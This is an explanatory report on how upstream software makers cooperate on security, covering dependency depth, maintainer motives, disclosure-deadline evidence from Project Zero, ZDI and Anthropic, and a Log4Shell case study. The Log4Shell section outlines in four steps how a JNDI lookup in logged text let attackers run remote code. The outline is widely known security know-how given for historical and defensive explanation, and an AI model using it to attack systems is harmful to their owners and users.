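# Track record of voluntary upstream cooperation in software supply chain security

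## What counts as voluntary cooperation by upstream software providers?

Software supply chain security deals with flaws and tampering that reach a program through components other people wrote. Developers call the makers of a component *upstream* and everyone who builds it into a product, or runs such a product, *downstream*. A company can be both. A phone maker is downstream of the firm that writes its chip drivers and upstream of the people who use its phones. Voluntary upstream cooperation is help that makers give downstream users, such as a fix for a flaw or a warning that one exists, when no law, contract or platform rule requires it.

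Companies need that help because they write only a small part of most programs they sell. Open-source code, which anyone may use and change for free, makes up 60 to 80 percent of modern software, according to estimates cited in the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (2020).

### How one application comes to hold hundreds of components

A developer who needs a web server usually adds a line to a file naming an existing package, and a tool downloads it from a package registry, a public service such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or Maven Central for Java. The tool also downloads the packages that this package needs, and any that those need in turn. The packages the developer named are direct dependencies, and the rest are indirect, or transitive, dependencies.

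Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, describes a Java project that names 8 packages and ends up with 127. One of the eight, a starter kit for web applications, brings in 47 others. Arafat also measured 500 popular projects, 50 from each of ten registries. The average Maven project named 5.4 packages and received another 74.9, while the average npm project named 30.9 and received another 52.8. Projects for Apple devices used almost no outside packages because Apple's system software already provides most of what they need.

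These counts depend heavily on method. The Python projects in Arafat's study had 6.1 indirect dependencies on average. *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of 378,573 Python packages, reports an average of 129.6, but it counts a package again each time it reappears in the dependency tree.

Commercial applications are larger still. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) examined 947 commercial codebases and found a mean of 1,180 open-source components per application, up from 911 a year earlier. About 64 percent of the components in a typical codebase were indirect. Black Duck is a security company that sells scanning tools and does many of these audits for company takeovers, so its sample does not represent all software.

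Developers often discover an indirect dependency only when it breaks. In 2016 a programmer in a dispute over a package name removed 273 packages from npm. One of them, left-pad, only aligned text, but widely used tools relied on it, so its removal broke builds for developers who had never chosen to use it.

### Who the makers are

Many makers of upstream software are volunteers. Thomas Depierre, a maintainer of open-source libraries (he reviews changes and releases new versions), set out their position in *I am not a supplier* (2022). He argues that a supplier has a business relationship with its customers, and that he has no such relationship. His licence offers the code "as is", without warranty, so a company that builds on it carries the risk. He would gladly become a supplier for a negotiated fee and under a different licence.

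Companies run other open-source projects, as Google does with Android, and salaried staff write much of the code. The licence usually gives downstream users no more guarantees than a volunteer project's does, but the company has staff to read bug reports.

A commercial vendor sells its component, and the buyer can write support, repair times or security paperwork into the contract. David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation would reserve the word "vendor" for such suppliers. In *Distinguish between source and vendor* (2023), he proposes "source" for anyone who supplies software, with or without payment. He argues that a maintainer can supply another copy of a program at almost no cost, but answering questions and filling in compliance forms takes time.

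The distinction matters because open-source code makes up the vast majority of the software supply chain, and its developers mostly have no contract with the companies that use it, as the computer scientist William Enck noted in a 2026 keynote. Official terms tend to obscure the lack of a contract. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, calls anyone who places software on the EU market a "manufacturer", and the two main formats for component lists have a "supplier" field. The blog post *Two kinds of attestation* (2026) attributes some of the confusion between companies and open-source projects to such terms.

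### What downstream users need

Downstream users depend on upstream makers for five things.

1. A timely fix. When someone finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, the people who know the code are usually best placed to repair it.
2. A warning. Users have to learn that the flaw exists and which versions contain it. The usual channel is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier. Even a finished fix can sit unused for a long time. Tim Willis of Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, calls the time before downstream products include an available fix the "upstream patch gap" (Willis (2025) announced a policy meant to shorten it).
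3. A list of ingredients, or SBOM (software bill of materials), in a form that machines can read. Companies can reconstruct part of it themselves. In Black Duck's audits, automated scans identified 84 percent of open-source components, and the rest took code matching or manual review.
4. Secure publishing, so that the package a user downloads is the one the maintainer released. Abu Ishgair, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, divide the making of software into writing the source, building it and packaging it, and attackers can interfere at each step. In 2019 someone took over the account of the maintainer of a Ruby package called strong_password and published a version that fetched further code from the internet. Two-factor login makes such a theft harder. Signing, a cryptographic proof of who published a package, lets users detect a substitute, and an attestation is a signed statement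 that someone built or checked the software in a stated way.
5. Continued maintenance. In 2018 attackers gained publishing rights to event-stream, a popular JavaScript library, by offering to help its overburdened maintainer. They then added code that stole cryptocurrency.

### Degrees of pressure

Upstream providers may give any of these kinds of help freely or under heavy pressure, and we can learn little about their goodwill from a record that mixes the two. It helps to distinguish six degrees of pressure.

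| Degree | What moves the maker | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | The maker's own initiative | Yes |
| Asked for | A request that the maker can decline | Yes |
| Paid for | A sponsor, employer or customer who covers the work | Yes, unless a contract obliges the maker to do it |
| Pushed by publicity | The prospect that outsiders will expose the problem | Yes |
| Required by a private rule | A platform or buyer that turns away makers who do not comply | No |
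| Required by law | A statute, a regulation or government purchasing policy (a *mandate*) | No |

Several of these affect Daniel Stenberg, as his inbox shows. He is a Swedish programmer who leads curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data that thousands of products contain. The project's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits its security team to acknowledging reports of flaws, which no law required when the project took this on.

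Requests for information have had mixed results. NASA once gave Stenberg five days to state where people develop curl and whether any of five named Chinese companies had contributed to it. According to his blog, he answered in full without charge and asked whether curl had flown in space. In January 2022 the insurer MetLife gave him 24 hours to answer eight questions about Log4j, a Java component in which researchers had just found the severe flaw known as Log4Shell. None of Stenberg's code has ever used Log4j. In *LogJ4 Security Inquiry* (2022) he says he replied that he would be happy to answer once MetLife had signed a support contract.

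In August 2024, the US Department of Energy emailed Stenberg to ask for a formal attestation that he developed libcurl, curl's code library, securely. Federal purchasing rules required the department to collect such forms from software producers. Stenberg, who published the email, had no contract with the department, so for him the message was a request, although its subject line said "ACTION REQUIRED". He referred the department to the company that sells curl support. A requirement imposed on a software user can therefore be only a request to the software's maker.

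It is harder to say whether cooperation is voluntary when an outsider sets a deadline. Project Zero reports a flaw privately and gives the maker 90 days, after which it publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. Under the rules in Google Project Zero (2019), it may add up to 14 days if a fix is nearly ready. Since July 2025 it has also announced, within about a week of each report, which product has a flaw. The policy was still in use in early November 2026, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws it had reported to Apple on October 30, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

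A software maker that misses a disclosure deadline breaks no law and can keep selling its product, but the details of the flaw become public, including to attackers. Microsoft missed the deadline for a serious flaw in its Edge browser, and Project Zero disclosed the flaw in 2018, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. An outsider's deadline therefore puts pressure on the maker without legally binding it, so a fix made to meet the deadline is still voluntary, though not unprompted.

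### Why a worthwhile fix can go unmade

Suppose a fix takes a maintainer 10 hours and later saves the maintainer 2 hours and each of 500 users one hour. The fix saves 502 hours in total, a net gain of 492, but leaves the maintainer 8 hours worse off. No user has a reason to do the work either, since it would take them 10 hours to save one.

The fix is worth making as soon as nine users need it (2 + 9 = 11 hours saved). Each additional user increases the total time saved, while the maintainer's loss stays at 8 hours. Economists call a benefit to people who take no part in the decision a positive externality. The users could cover the maintainer's loss by contributing just under a minute each, since 8 hours would be split 500 ways. But once the fix is public, anyone can copy it without contributing, so each user does best by leaving the other 499 to cover the loss.

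Something else has to be worth more than 8 hours to the maintainer. The usual candidates are reputation, their own use of the software, pay and pride in the work.

The calculation already counts the benefit from a person's own use of the software as the 2 hours. That benefit outweighs the work only if it exceeds 10 hours, as it would for a company with thousands of affected machines, which would gain by writing the fix itself and sending it upstream.

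There is a fair amount of evidence on the other motives. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combines 41 studies of why people contribute to open-source projects and similar ventures. It measures how closely each motive is related to the work people do, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation).

- Pay scored 0.25 overall, and 0.34 when researchers counted actual payment instead of a wish for money.
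- Reputation scored 0.35 on platforms that display points, ranks or badges and 0.00 on platforms that do not.
- Enjoyment, the nearest thing in the data to pride in the work, scored 0.24.
- Own use, which the studies lump together with the wish to return a favour, scored 0.16, and the margin of error included zero.

These modest correlations cannot prove cause, but they suggest that pay works mainly by giving people time, and that reputation works only where others can see the contribution. Omidmand and Nosratabadi found no sign that pay reduces enjoyment. They also found that people's motives predict their plans better than their work. The wish to help others correlated at 0.53 with the intention to keep contributing but only 0.21 with effort, so surveys of intentions will overstate how much people actually help.

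Most of this evidence concerns contributing in general, and security chores may be less rewarding. *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2020 survey of 242 contributors, in which 93 percent said they contributed to improve their skills and an average of 91 percent agreed with statements about fun. Yet contributors in another 2020 survey, with almost 1,200 respondents, spent only 2.27 percent of their time on security and had little wish to spend more, according to BetaNews' *Open source developers spend less than three percent of their time on security*. Someone who enjoys building a new feature enough to spend 8 hours on it may enjoy repairing an old one far less.

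### Four tests for the evidence

Figures about upstream help are easy to misread, and four questions catch most of the mistakes.

Black Duck found that 93 percent of codebases contained components with no development in two years or more. This figure does not give the share of components that are stale, because a codebase needs only one to count. If every codebase held 1,180 components and the stale ones were spread evenly, about one stale component in 440 would be enough to produce the 93 percent, though the true share may be far higher. Survey results also depend on who was reached. In the survey that BetaNews reported, 51.65 percent of respondents were paid for open-source work, compared with 26 percent in the survey by Gerosa and colleagues, who recruited largely through social media and personal contacts.

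Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy* reports that, around the start of 2020, Project Zero said vendors had fixed 97.7 percent of the flaws it reported within its 90-day deadline. All of those vendors faced the deadline, so the figure shows that it was achievable but not how much it affected repair times. Measuring that effect would require repair times from similar vendors without a deadline, or from the same vendors before the policy.

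Voluntary cooperation can be of poor quality. According to ITPro, Project Zero worried that some companies met its disclosure deadlines by "papering over the cracks". From January 2020 it withheld details for the full 90 days by default, even when a fix came early, so that vendors had less reason to rush. Component lists can have the same problem. A list that named only direct dependencies would omit 64 percent of the components in Black Duck's typical codebase, but a count of published lists would still include it.

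Software makers may fail to cooperate because they are unwilling or because they lack the means. According to the Linux Foundation's 2020 paper, some developers skip good security practice because they lack the resources, expertise or support, and others do not know about it. Money, tools or training can help them. A rule or bad publicity is better suited to a maker who could act but prefers not to, and the same rule may drive an overstretched volunteer to quit. Stenberg could have told MetLife in one line that curl does not use Log4j, but he objected to a stranger's demand for free work. Depierre barely has time for the libraries he maintains, and he also refuses to accept rules from companies that pay him nothing. A fee might remove both obstacles, since he offers to work the way a buyer wants once the buyer pays.

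## Do software makers fix reported flaws when nobody sets a deadline?

Most software makers eventually fix reported flaws when nobody sets a deadline, but they often take more than half a year. The best evidence comes from an organisation that introduced a deadline in 2010, which let researchers compare the periods before and after. Google Project Zero has far more data, but nearly all of it concerns flaws with a deadline.

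### From private report to publication

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and holds back the details until a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. A typical case has six steps, and the maker can delay most of them.

1. **Report.** The finder sends a technical description, often with a small program that triggers the flaw. Project Zero uses the maker's official security contact and often suggests a patch.
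2. **Acknowledgement.** Someone at the maker's end confirms that the report has arrived. The AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models search open-source code for flaws, had reported 5,087 by November 2, 2026, and maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them, according to Anthropic (2026). When nobody answers, a finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that handles flaw reports.
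3. **Triage.** The maker reproduces the flaw and decides how serious it is. It may reject the report or rank it below other work.
4. **Repair.** Developers write a patch and test it.
5. **Release.** The maker ships the patch to users.
6. **Publication.** The maker or the finder publishes the details, usually with a CVE identifier.

Developers often write a patch faster than they release it. Schoen (2022), a member of Project Zero, measured the two stages separately for web browsers with public source code. On average, Chrome's developers published a patch 5.3 days after the report and took another 24.6 days to ship it. For WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, the two stages took 11.6 and 61.1 days. Attackers can read a public patch before it ships, so a slow release may be worse for users than a slow repair.

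In the older form of coordinated disclosure, the software maker chose when to publish a flaw. A maker could avoid publication by never finishing the repair, and a finder who had promised to wait could do little except send reminders. A disclosure deadline lets the finder choose the publication date.

### Does publication speed up a patch?

Before there was much data on deadlines, researchers compared flaws that became public before a patch existed with flaws that stayed secret. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. It used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study time until death, to study the time until a software maker released a patch. The method includes flaws that still had no patch when the study ended, because dropping them would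 make the makers look faster than they were.

Arora and colleagues found that publishing a flaw raised the chance of a patch coming out at a given moment, if it had not come out already, to nearly two and a half times its original level. Their earlier conference paper put the increase at 137 percent, which makes the chance 2.37 times the original. If a maker had a 0.5 percent chance of releasing a patch on any given day, half of such flaws would have a patch after about 138 days. At 2.37 times that chance, half would have one after about 58 days.

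*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), the conference paper, also estimated that publishing a flaw immediately brought its patch forward by almost 29 days. Both versions report that open-source makers patched faster than closed-source ones and that makers fixed severe flaws sooner.

However, nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reanalyzed the team's data from 2001 to 2003. In a simple plot, public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. The blogger suspected that finders kept the most dangerous flaws private and that makers fixed those first. Using a model that adjusted for severity, year and type of maker, the blogger concluded that private reports took 35 percent longer to patch. A later version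 raised this to 63 percent.

The published output does not support that conclusion. The model estimates the hazard of a patch, so the positive coefficient for private reports means that their patches came sooner, if the post labels the variable correctly. The effect also changes from year to year, and at average severity the coefficients multiply the hazard for private reports by about 2.8 in 2001, 1.4 in 2002 and 0.7 in 2003. The re-analysis therefore neither confirms nor refutes the original finding, but it does show that the results depend heavily on which flaws finders choose to publish.

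The baseline is also a problem. Some of the flaws counted as secret probably had a deadline already, since CERT/CC began giving makers 45 days in 2002.

### One organisation, before and after a deadline

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys software flaws from independent researchers and reports them to the makers. On August 4, 2010, it announced that it would publish flaws after six months, whether or not a patch existed. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) compared 87 days of ZDI reports from before the announcement with 87 days of reports from after it. The earlier period ended at least six months before the announcement, so that makers had each flaw for six months before they heard of the deadline.

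| | Before the deadline | Under the six-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 56 | 81 |
| Median days from report to patch or announcement | 190 | 118 |
| Took more than six months | 29 (51.8%) | 21 (25.9%) |
| Announced without a patch | 1 | 12 |

If the deadline had made no difference, a gap this large in the share of late fixes would turn up about once in a thousand samples. As the left-hand column shows, about half of the flaws without a deadline took more than six months, although nearly all had a patch by the time ZDI announced them.

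The drawback of the deadline was that ZDI announced more flaws without a patch, 15 percent of the later ones compared with 2 percent of the earlier ones (last row). ZDI also applied the deadline leniently. It waited for the patches for nine of the 21 late flaws, which came in the seventh month.

McQueen and colleagues doubted that the 45- and 60-day deadlines other organisations used were realistic, though they found no data that would firmly support or refute them. Of 473 flaws that ZDI disclosed between November 2009 and April 2011, makers had dealt with only about 15 percent within 45 days and 17 percent within 60. Publicity without a deadline did not guarantee a fix either. Contestants at the hacking competition Pwn2Own used 15 new flaws between 2007 and 2010. Makers fixed seven within 60 days, but five still had no patch after at least 310 days.

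ZDI later cut its deadline to 120 days after studying nine years of its own records, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,417 ZDI notices and found that the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. That is close to the 118 days under the six-month deadline. The two samples are not strictly comparable, but the shorter deadline does not seem to have changed the typical fix time much.

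### Project Zero's 96.9 percent

Before Project Zero existed, its researchers had spent more than a decade reporting flaws without deadlines. Project Zero recalls that makers took over six months to fix many flaws and never fixed others. The team gives no counts, but its account agrees with ZDI's figures.

Project Zero tracked 1,927 flaws under its 90-day deadline from February 2015 to July 2025. Makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in a 14-day grace period, and Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. Project Zero includes the grace period when it reports that makers fixed 96.9 percent "under deadline". Without the grace period, the figure is 85 percent.

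The count also leaves out flaws that makers declined to fix. Between 2019 and 2021 these made up 14 of 376 reports, according to Schoen.

The grace period, introduced in February 2015, accounts for most of the apparent improvement since then. Project Zero's lifetime total is 2,131 flaws, of which it published 95 unfixed. Subtracting the later figures leaves 204 flaws from before the grace period, and 35 of them (17 percent) had no patch on day 90. Of the later flaws, 15 percent had no patch on day 90, but most of those got one within the next two weeks.

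The record has not improved since. AskWoody's *Google Project Zero* quotes the team's count for its first four and a half years with the grace period, when it published 36 of 1,434 flaws (2.5 percent) without a fix. Among the remaining 493 flaws, 24 (4.9 percent) were unfixed.

Average repair times fell for a while, from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that a change in what the researchers chose to examine could also have caused the drop. Over the three years, Linux developers averaged 25 days, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Microsoft releases most patches once a month, which Schoen suspects is why it used the grace period so often.

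### The 2026 reports, recounted

On November 3, 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* tracker listed 57 closed reports, 44 still within the 90-day deadline and 6 overdue. Averaging only the closed reports would make software makers look faster than they are, because a flaw reported in September would be included only if it had been fixed quickly. The 46 flaws that Project Zero had reported at least 90 days earlier are a fairer sample.

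| Maker | Flaws | Fixed by day 90 | Fixed on days 91 to 104 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects (Linux kernel, FreeType, libheif) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Samsung | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Google (Pixel, Android, V8) | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Adobe | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Imagination (graphics chips) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Apple and Microsoft | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **46** | **37 (80%)** | **3** | **6** |

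The median fix took about 11 days for the open-source projects and about 77 for the companies, if we count the six unfixed flaws as the slowest. Developers of FreeType, a library that draws fonts, took between zero and four days. The two medians are not fully comparable, because the tracker doesn't show when any of the ten open-source fixes reached users' devices. A repaired kernel still has to reach the phones that run it, and Willis includes that delay in the upstream patch gap.

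Five of the six overdue flaws are in products made by Google, which employs Project Zero. Four are in Pixel phones and one is in Android. Project Zero reported two of the Pixel flaws on March 17, 231 days before the update. Google fixed the three flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, in 12, 21 and 58 days, so speed varies a great deal within one company.

The tracker for 2025 has similar cases. Project Zero reports that Google took about 200 days to fix each of three flaws in a component called BigWave, and that Meta took 148 days to fix one flaw. Microsoft fixed 7 of 12 flaws after day 90, though all seven within the grace period. By contrast, Google fixed 53 of 56 flaws by day 90 in 2019 to 2021.

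### How much of this is the deadline's doing?

Project Zero's figures have no control group, but the team reports improvements at two unnamed software makers. One responded 40 percent faster over seven years, and the other doubled the frequency of its security updates. They may have improved for reasons other than deadlines, such as better testing tools.

ZDI's figures have a proper baseline, but two other organisations, including Google's security team, announced 60-day deadlines in the same year. Software makers may have been responding to a wider change in attitudes as well as to ZDI.

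Project Zero's reputation probably matters too. Schoen concedes that its reports may be outliers, both because makers know it will publish and because they trust its findings. Linux allows a rough comparison. Its developers fixed 24 of 25 Project Zero flaws within 90 days in 2019 to 2021. Lbath and colleagues also list reports from syzbot, which automatically tests operating-system kernels, chiefly Linux. Developers fixed only 26 percent of its 8,387 reports from 2019 to 2023 within 90 days. The deadline is only one of several differences, since a syzbot report may describe a harmless crash and no expert has explained it first. Still, the comparison shows that largely the same developers can respond at very different speeds depending on the report and its source.

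Arora and colleagues saw a similar effect, since makers responded more slowly to flaws that did not come through CERT/CC.

Three large companies with security staff, Microsoft, Apple and Google, received 64 percent of Project Zero's reports from 2019 to 2021. Evidence on smaller projects is mixed. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of npm packages in which maintainers took 11 days on average to fix a flaw. It also cites an analysis of 1,396 reports about Python packages, in which maintainers dealt with 41 percent only after the flaw was public, with a median delay of two months.

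Anthropic's reports to open-source projects fared much worse. Maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 by May 22, 2026, according to the mailing-list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith 2026). By November 2 they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12 percent. Lbath and colleagues found that the share was 25 percent for reports an outside security firm had checked first and 5 percent for those Anthropic sent directly. Many of these reports were less than 90 days old, so the final share will be higher.

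Anthropic had a 90-day deadline but had not enforced it consistently. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company acknowledged on November 16 that some serious flaws were past the deadline and still unpublished, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Its figures therefore don't show whether a firm deadline works on small projects, but they suggest that an inconsistently enforced one achieves little when thousands of reports arrive at once and few people can check them.

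The studies that include a period without deadlines are old. Arora's data end around 2003 and McQueen's in 2011, before many makers had regular security releases or paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Nobody seems to have repeated either comparison with recent data, perhaps because so many finders now set deadlines. Deadlines fairly clearly speed up fixes, but the size of the effect today is therefore uncertain. Pressure from legislators seems to work the same way, since *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that makers patched faster under it.

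### The case against deadlines

One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps attackers while users have no defence. Microsoft has long made a similar argument, that faster is not always better. Project Zero's researchers reply that they usually publish only one part of what an attack needs, and that an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could generally have found another way in. They add that a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline, and that attackers often find the same flaws independently, so secrecy protects users less than it seems to.

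Parts of this reply are now less convincing. The Pixel flaws show that a patch does not always follow soon. Project Zero also used to argue that turning one of its reports into a working attack took considerable effort, but its members now accept that AI has weakened that argument. Silvanovich (2026), writing for the team in *Policy and Disclosure*, says it is reasonable to assume attackers can exploit a flaw almost as soon as a patch appears.

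If many people can find the same flaw with a language model, keeping quiet about it protects users for a shorter time. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that makers owed finders a quick response because finders supplied rare insight and kept it confidential, and that neither is worth much now. He thinks the hard part is working out which reports are real. According to Lbath and colleagues, Linux maintainers already ask finders to treat any flaw found with a language model as public. Fox, who works at Red Hat, a company that sells Linux, takes the opposite view in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026) and wants people and trust to keep governing disclosure however fast AI becomes.

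Attackers do not yet seem to be moving faster in practice. Lbath and colleagues found that, for flaws the US government lists as under attack, the median time from CVE record to listing stayed between 2 and 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026.

Setting deadlines for some flaws may delay fixes for others. Project Zero acknowledges that some software makers have put its reports ahead of others, so part of the speed it measures may come from postponing other fixes, some of them more urgent. It proposes that more of the people who find flaws set deadlines, so that makers would rank flaws by danger. That might work for a company that can hire more staff, but a maintainer with two free evenings a week would just miss more deadlines.

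Project Zero and Anthropic have both decided to shorten the time they give software makers to fix reported flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. Project Zero abolished its grace period on November 13, 2026, and will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It is shortening the deadline in stages because the makers it consulted warned that those who cannot meet a deadline may stop trying.

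Makers would have to fix flaws much faster. Of the 46 flaws in the recount above, 31 were still unfixed on day 30 and 25 on day 60. Some makers can already go faster, at least occasionally. Microsoft fixed none of its 12 flaws from 2025 in under 75 days, but it fixed two in 2026 in 8 and 19 days.

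## What did Log4Shell show about cooperation on each side?

The volunteers who maintain Log4j released a fix for Log4Shell 16 days after they learned of the flaw, apparently without anyone setting them a deadline. Five years later, developers still download vulnerable versions millions of times a month.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board, a panel of US officials and industry security experts, relied on voluntary answers from nearly 80 organisations and individuals.

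### How a log entry could take over a server

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep a log, a running record of events such as logins and errors. Developers downloaded it 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, and by mid-December almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it.

Version 2 of Log4j could also replace terms in a message with other values. If a message contained a dollar sign followed by a term in curly brackets, Log4j looked up a value for the term and wrote that value into the log. *Sunday Tabletop* (2026), a training exercise by BB Tech Tools, explains that one of these lookups used the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), which lets a Java program fetch an object from another computer. An attack took four steps.

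1. The attacker typed a JNDI lookup, with the address of a server the attacker controlled, into something the application would log, such as a username box.
2. The application passed the text to Log4j.
3. Log4j treated the text as a lookup and contacted the attacker's server.
4. The application loaded Java code from that server and ran it.

The attacker needed no password and no click from a user. The flaw scored 10.0 in the US National Vulnerability Database, the maximum on the standard severity scale.

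A member of the open-source community proposed the JNDI lookup in July 2013 and supplied the code, which the Log4j team accepted within about a day. Researchers described related attacks on Java programs in 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2019. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, two of them demonstrated how an attacker could run code through JNDI lookups, but the feature stayed in Log4j.

### From a private email to mass attacks

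| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 24, 2021 | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, emails the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j. |
| November 29–30 | Log4j developers discuss fixes in two public pull requests, proposed code changes that anyone can read. |
| December 1–2 | Someone tries out an attack that resembles the engineer's test code. A technology company later reports this to the Board. |
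| December 5 | The team commits the fix to the public code. |
| December 6 | The team marks a release candidate, a trial version. It publishes no advisory. |
| December 9 | BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posts a partly blacked-out screenshot of a working attack on WeChat. Attacks begin. |
| December 10 | Apache releases version 2.15.0 and publishes the CVE record. |
| December 14 | Apache publishes a second flaw that lets attackers run code. Version 2.16.0 fixes it. |
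| December 18 | Apache publishes a flaw that lets attackers crash a program. Version 2.17.0 fixes it. |
| December 28 | Apache publishes a flaw open to attackers who can edit Log4j's settings. Version 2.17.1 fixes it. |

Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts a second to exploit it.

### The engineer and the Log4j team

The Alibaba engineer did everything expected of a finder under coordinated disclosure. The first email described the flaw, pointed to the faulty code and included a working demonstration. On December 9 the engineer wrote again to warn Apache about the WeChat post. No law or contract seems to have required either message, so this is the clearest case of unprompted help in the incident, and it came from a company that used Log4j.

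The Log4j team worked quickly, and its fix reached the public code after 11 days, the median for open-source projects in the recount of Project Zero's 2026 reports. The team took five more days to prepare a release, hurrying once the flaw had leaked.

The Log4j team can be slower when a flaw attracts less attention. According to the vulnerability database GCVE, two researchers reported another flaw in the software on February 16, 2026. It was apparently still private 27 days later, when someone else reported it independently.

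The team was weakest at keeping the flaw secret. It developed the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do, and titled the proposed change of November 30 "Restrict LDAP access via JNDI" (LDAP is a protocol for querying directories). An informed reader could have guessed the flaw from that title. Users received no advisory until December 10, so an attacker watching the code had a head start of up to 11 days. The Board suspects that BoundaryX worked out the flaw from the release candidate, but BoundaryX did not answer its questions.

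An embargo would have let product makers prepare updates in secret, but Apache judged it impractical because so many products contained Log4j. This was reasonable, since the team had no list of its users and thousands of companies probably could not have kept the secret. However, the vulnerability did not stay secret, and users got no early warning.

The Board recommends that projects treat a publicly visible security fix as disclosure of the flaw and issue an advisory at the same time. An advisory on December 5 would have alerted attackers as well as users five days before a finished release, but users could at least have deleted the vulnerable file, as many did later. Writing the fix in private and publishing it with the release would probably have been better.

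### Was the feature a mistake?

The Board concluded that a focused review in 2013 by someone who understood JNDI's security risks could have found the flaw, which it described as "unintended functionality." It noted that the volunteers had no resources for such a review.

Poul-Henning Kamp, a Danish programmer who was one of the main developers of the FreeBSD operating system, disputes that description in *CSRB's Opus One*. He argues that Log4j's developers added the feature deliberately and that it worked as they intended. He criticises the Board for listing the warnings of 2015 to 2019 in an appendix without asking why nobody had reconsidered the feature. He also says that Log4j's documentation should have warned developers about logging unfiltered text from potentially hostile sources, and that, as far as he can tell, it never did.

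Kamp doesn't blame the volunteers for failing to predict how people would use Log4j. In 1994 he wrote a stopgap password scrambler for FreeBSD, and within two years it protected about half of the passwords on the internet. He thinks authors should write down their design assumptions where users will find them, and revisit them regularly.

Both descriptions of the flaw can be right. The developers meant Log4j to fetch values from other computers, but presumably did not mean to let strangers choose which ones. Kamp is right that the Board neglected the design decision. Better documentation would have had a limited effect, though, because many developers got Log4j as an indirect dependency and had no reason to read its manual.

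The Log4j project has since begun to do something like what Kamp wanted. An AI tool, with help from a Log4j maintainer, drafted a threat model, which describes the attacks a program should withstand. The vulnerability database CIRCL has a copy of the draft, dated May 13, 2026.

People still disagree about where Log4j's responsibility ends. In August 2026 researchers published an attack on applications that accept Log4j's log records from other machines as serialized Java objects. The software company Elastic reproduced it only after adding two things that Log4j does not include. Log4j's maintainers closed the report because they consider accepting untrusted objects to be the application's error, according to Field Effect's *New research raises questions around Log4j 2 LogEvent deserialization* (2026).

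Reviewing code also takes much less work than it did in 2013. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports that Apache scanned 230 of its repositories in three days in August 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Apache's developers had told the Board that automated testing would not have caught Log4Shell but that an extensive audit might have. A language model can examine code more like an auditor does, so it might have a better chance than automated testing, though any reviewer would find it hard to spot a flaw in a feature that works as designed.

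AI also takes up the volunteers' time. In *Addressing AI-slop in security*, Log4j maintainer ppkarwasz planned to spend at most 20 percent of their Log4j time on the many AI-generated reports, sorting reports quickly and letting questionable ones wait for weeks or months. The Alibaba engineer's report would have gone to the front of the queue because it included a working demonstration, but a report of a real flaw with less evidence might have had to wait.

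### Vendors and the companies that ran Log4j

Vendors that had built Log4j into their products shared information generously. Microsoft and Google published guidance within two days of the disclosure. Members of an industry group run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave the agency 17 threat analyses days before publishing them. Amazon released a free tool that disabled the dangerous lookup in running programs, so companies did not have to restart them.

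Vendors were less reliable at updating their own products than at giving advice, and the Board found that missing vendor updates held many organisations back. Customers had to delete files, block outgoing network traffic or unplug machines while they waited. Much of the difference may be because advice takes a security company little effort and advertises its skill, whereas updating a product requires engineers to find every copy of Log4j and test the replacement.

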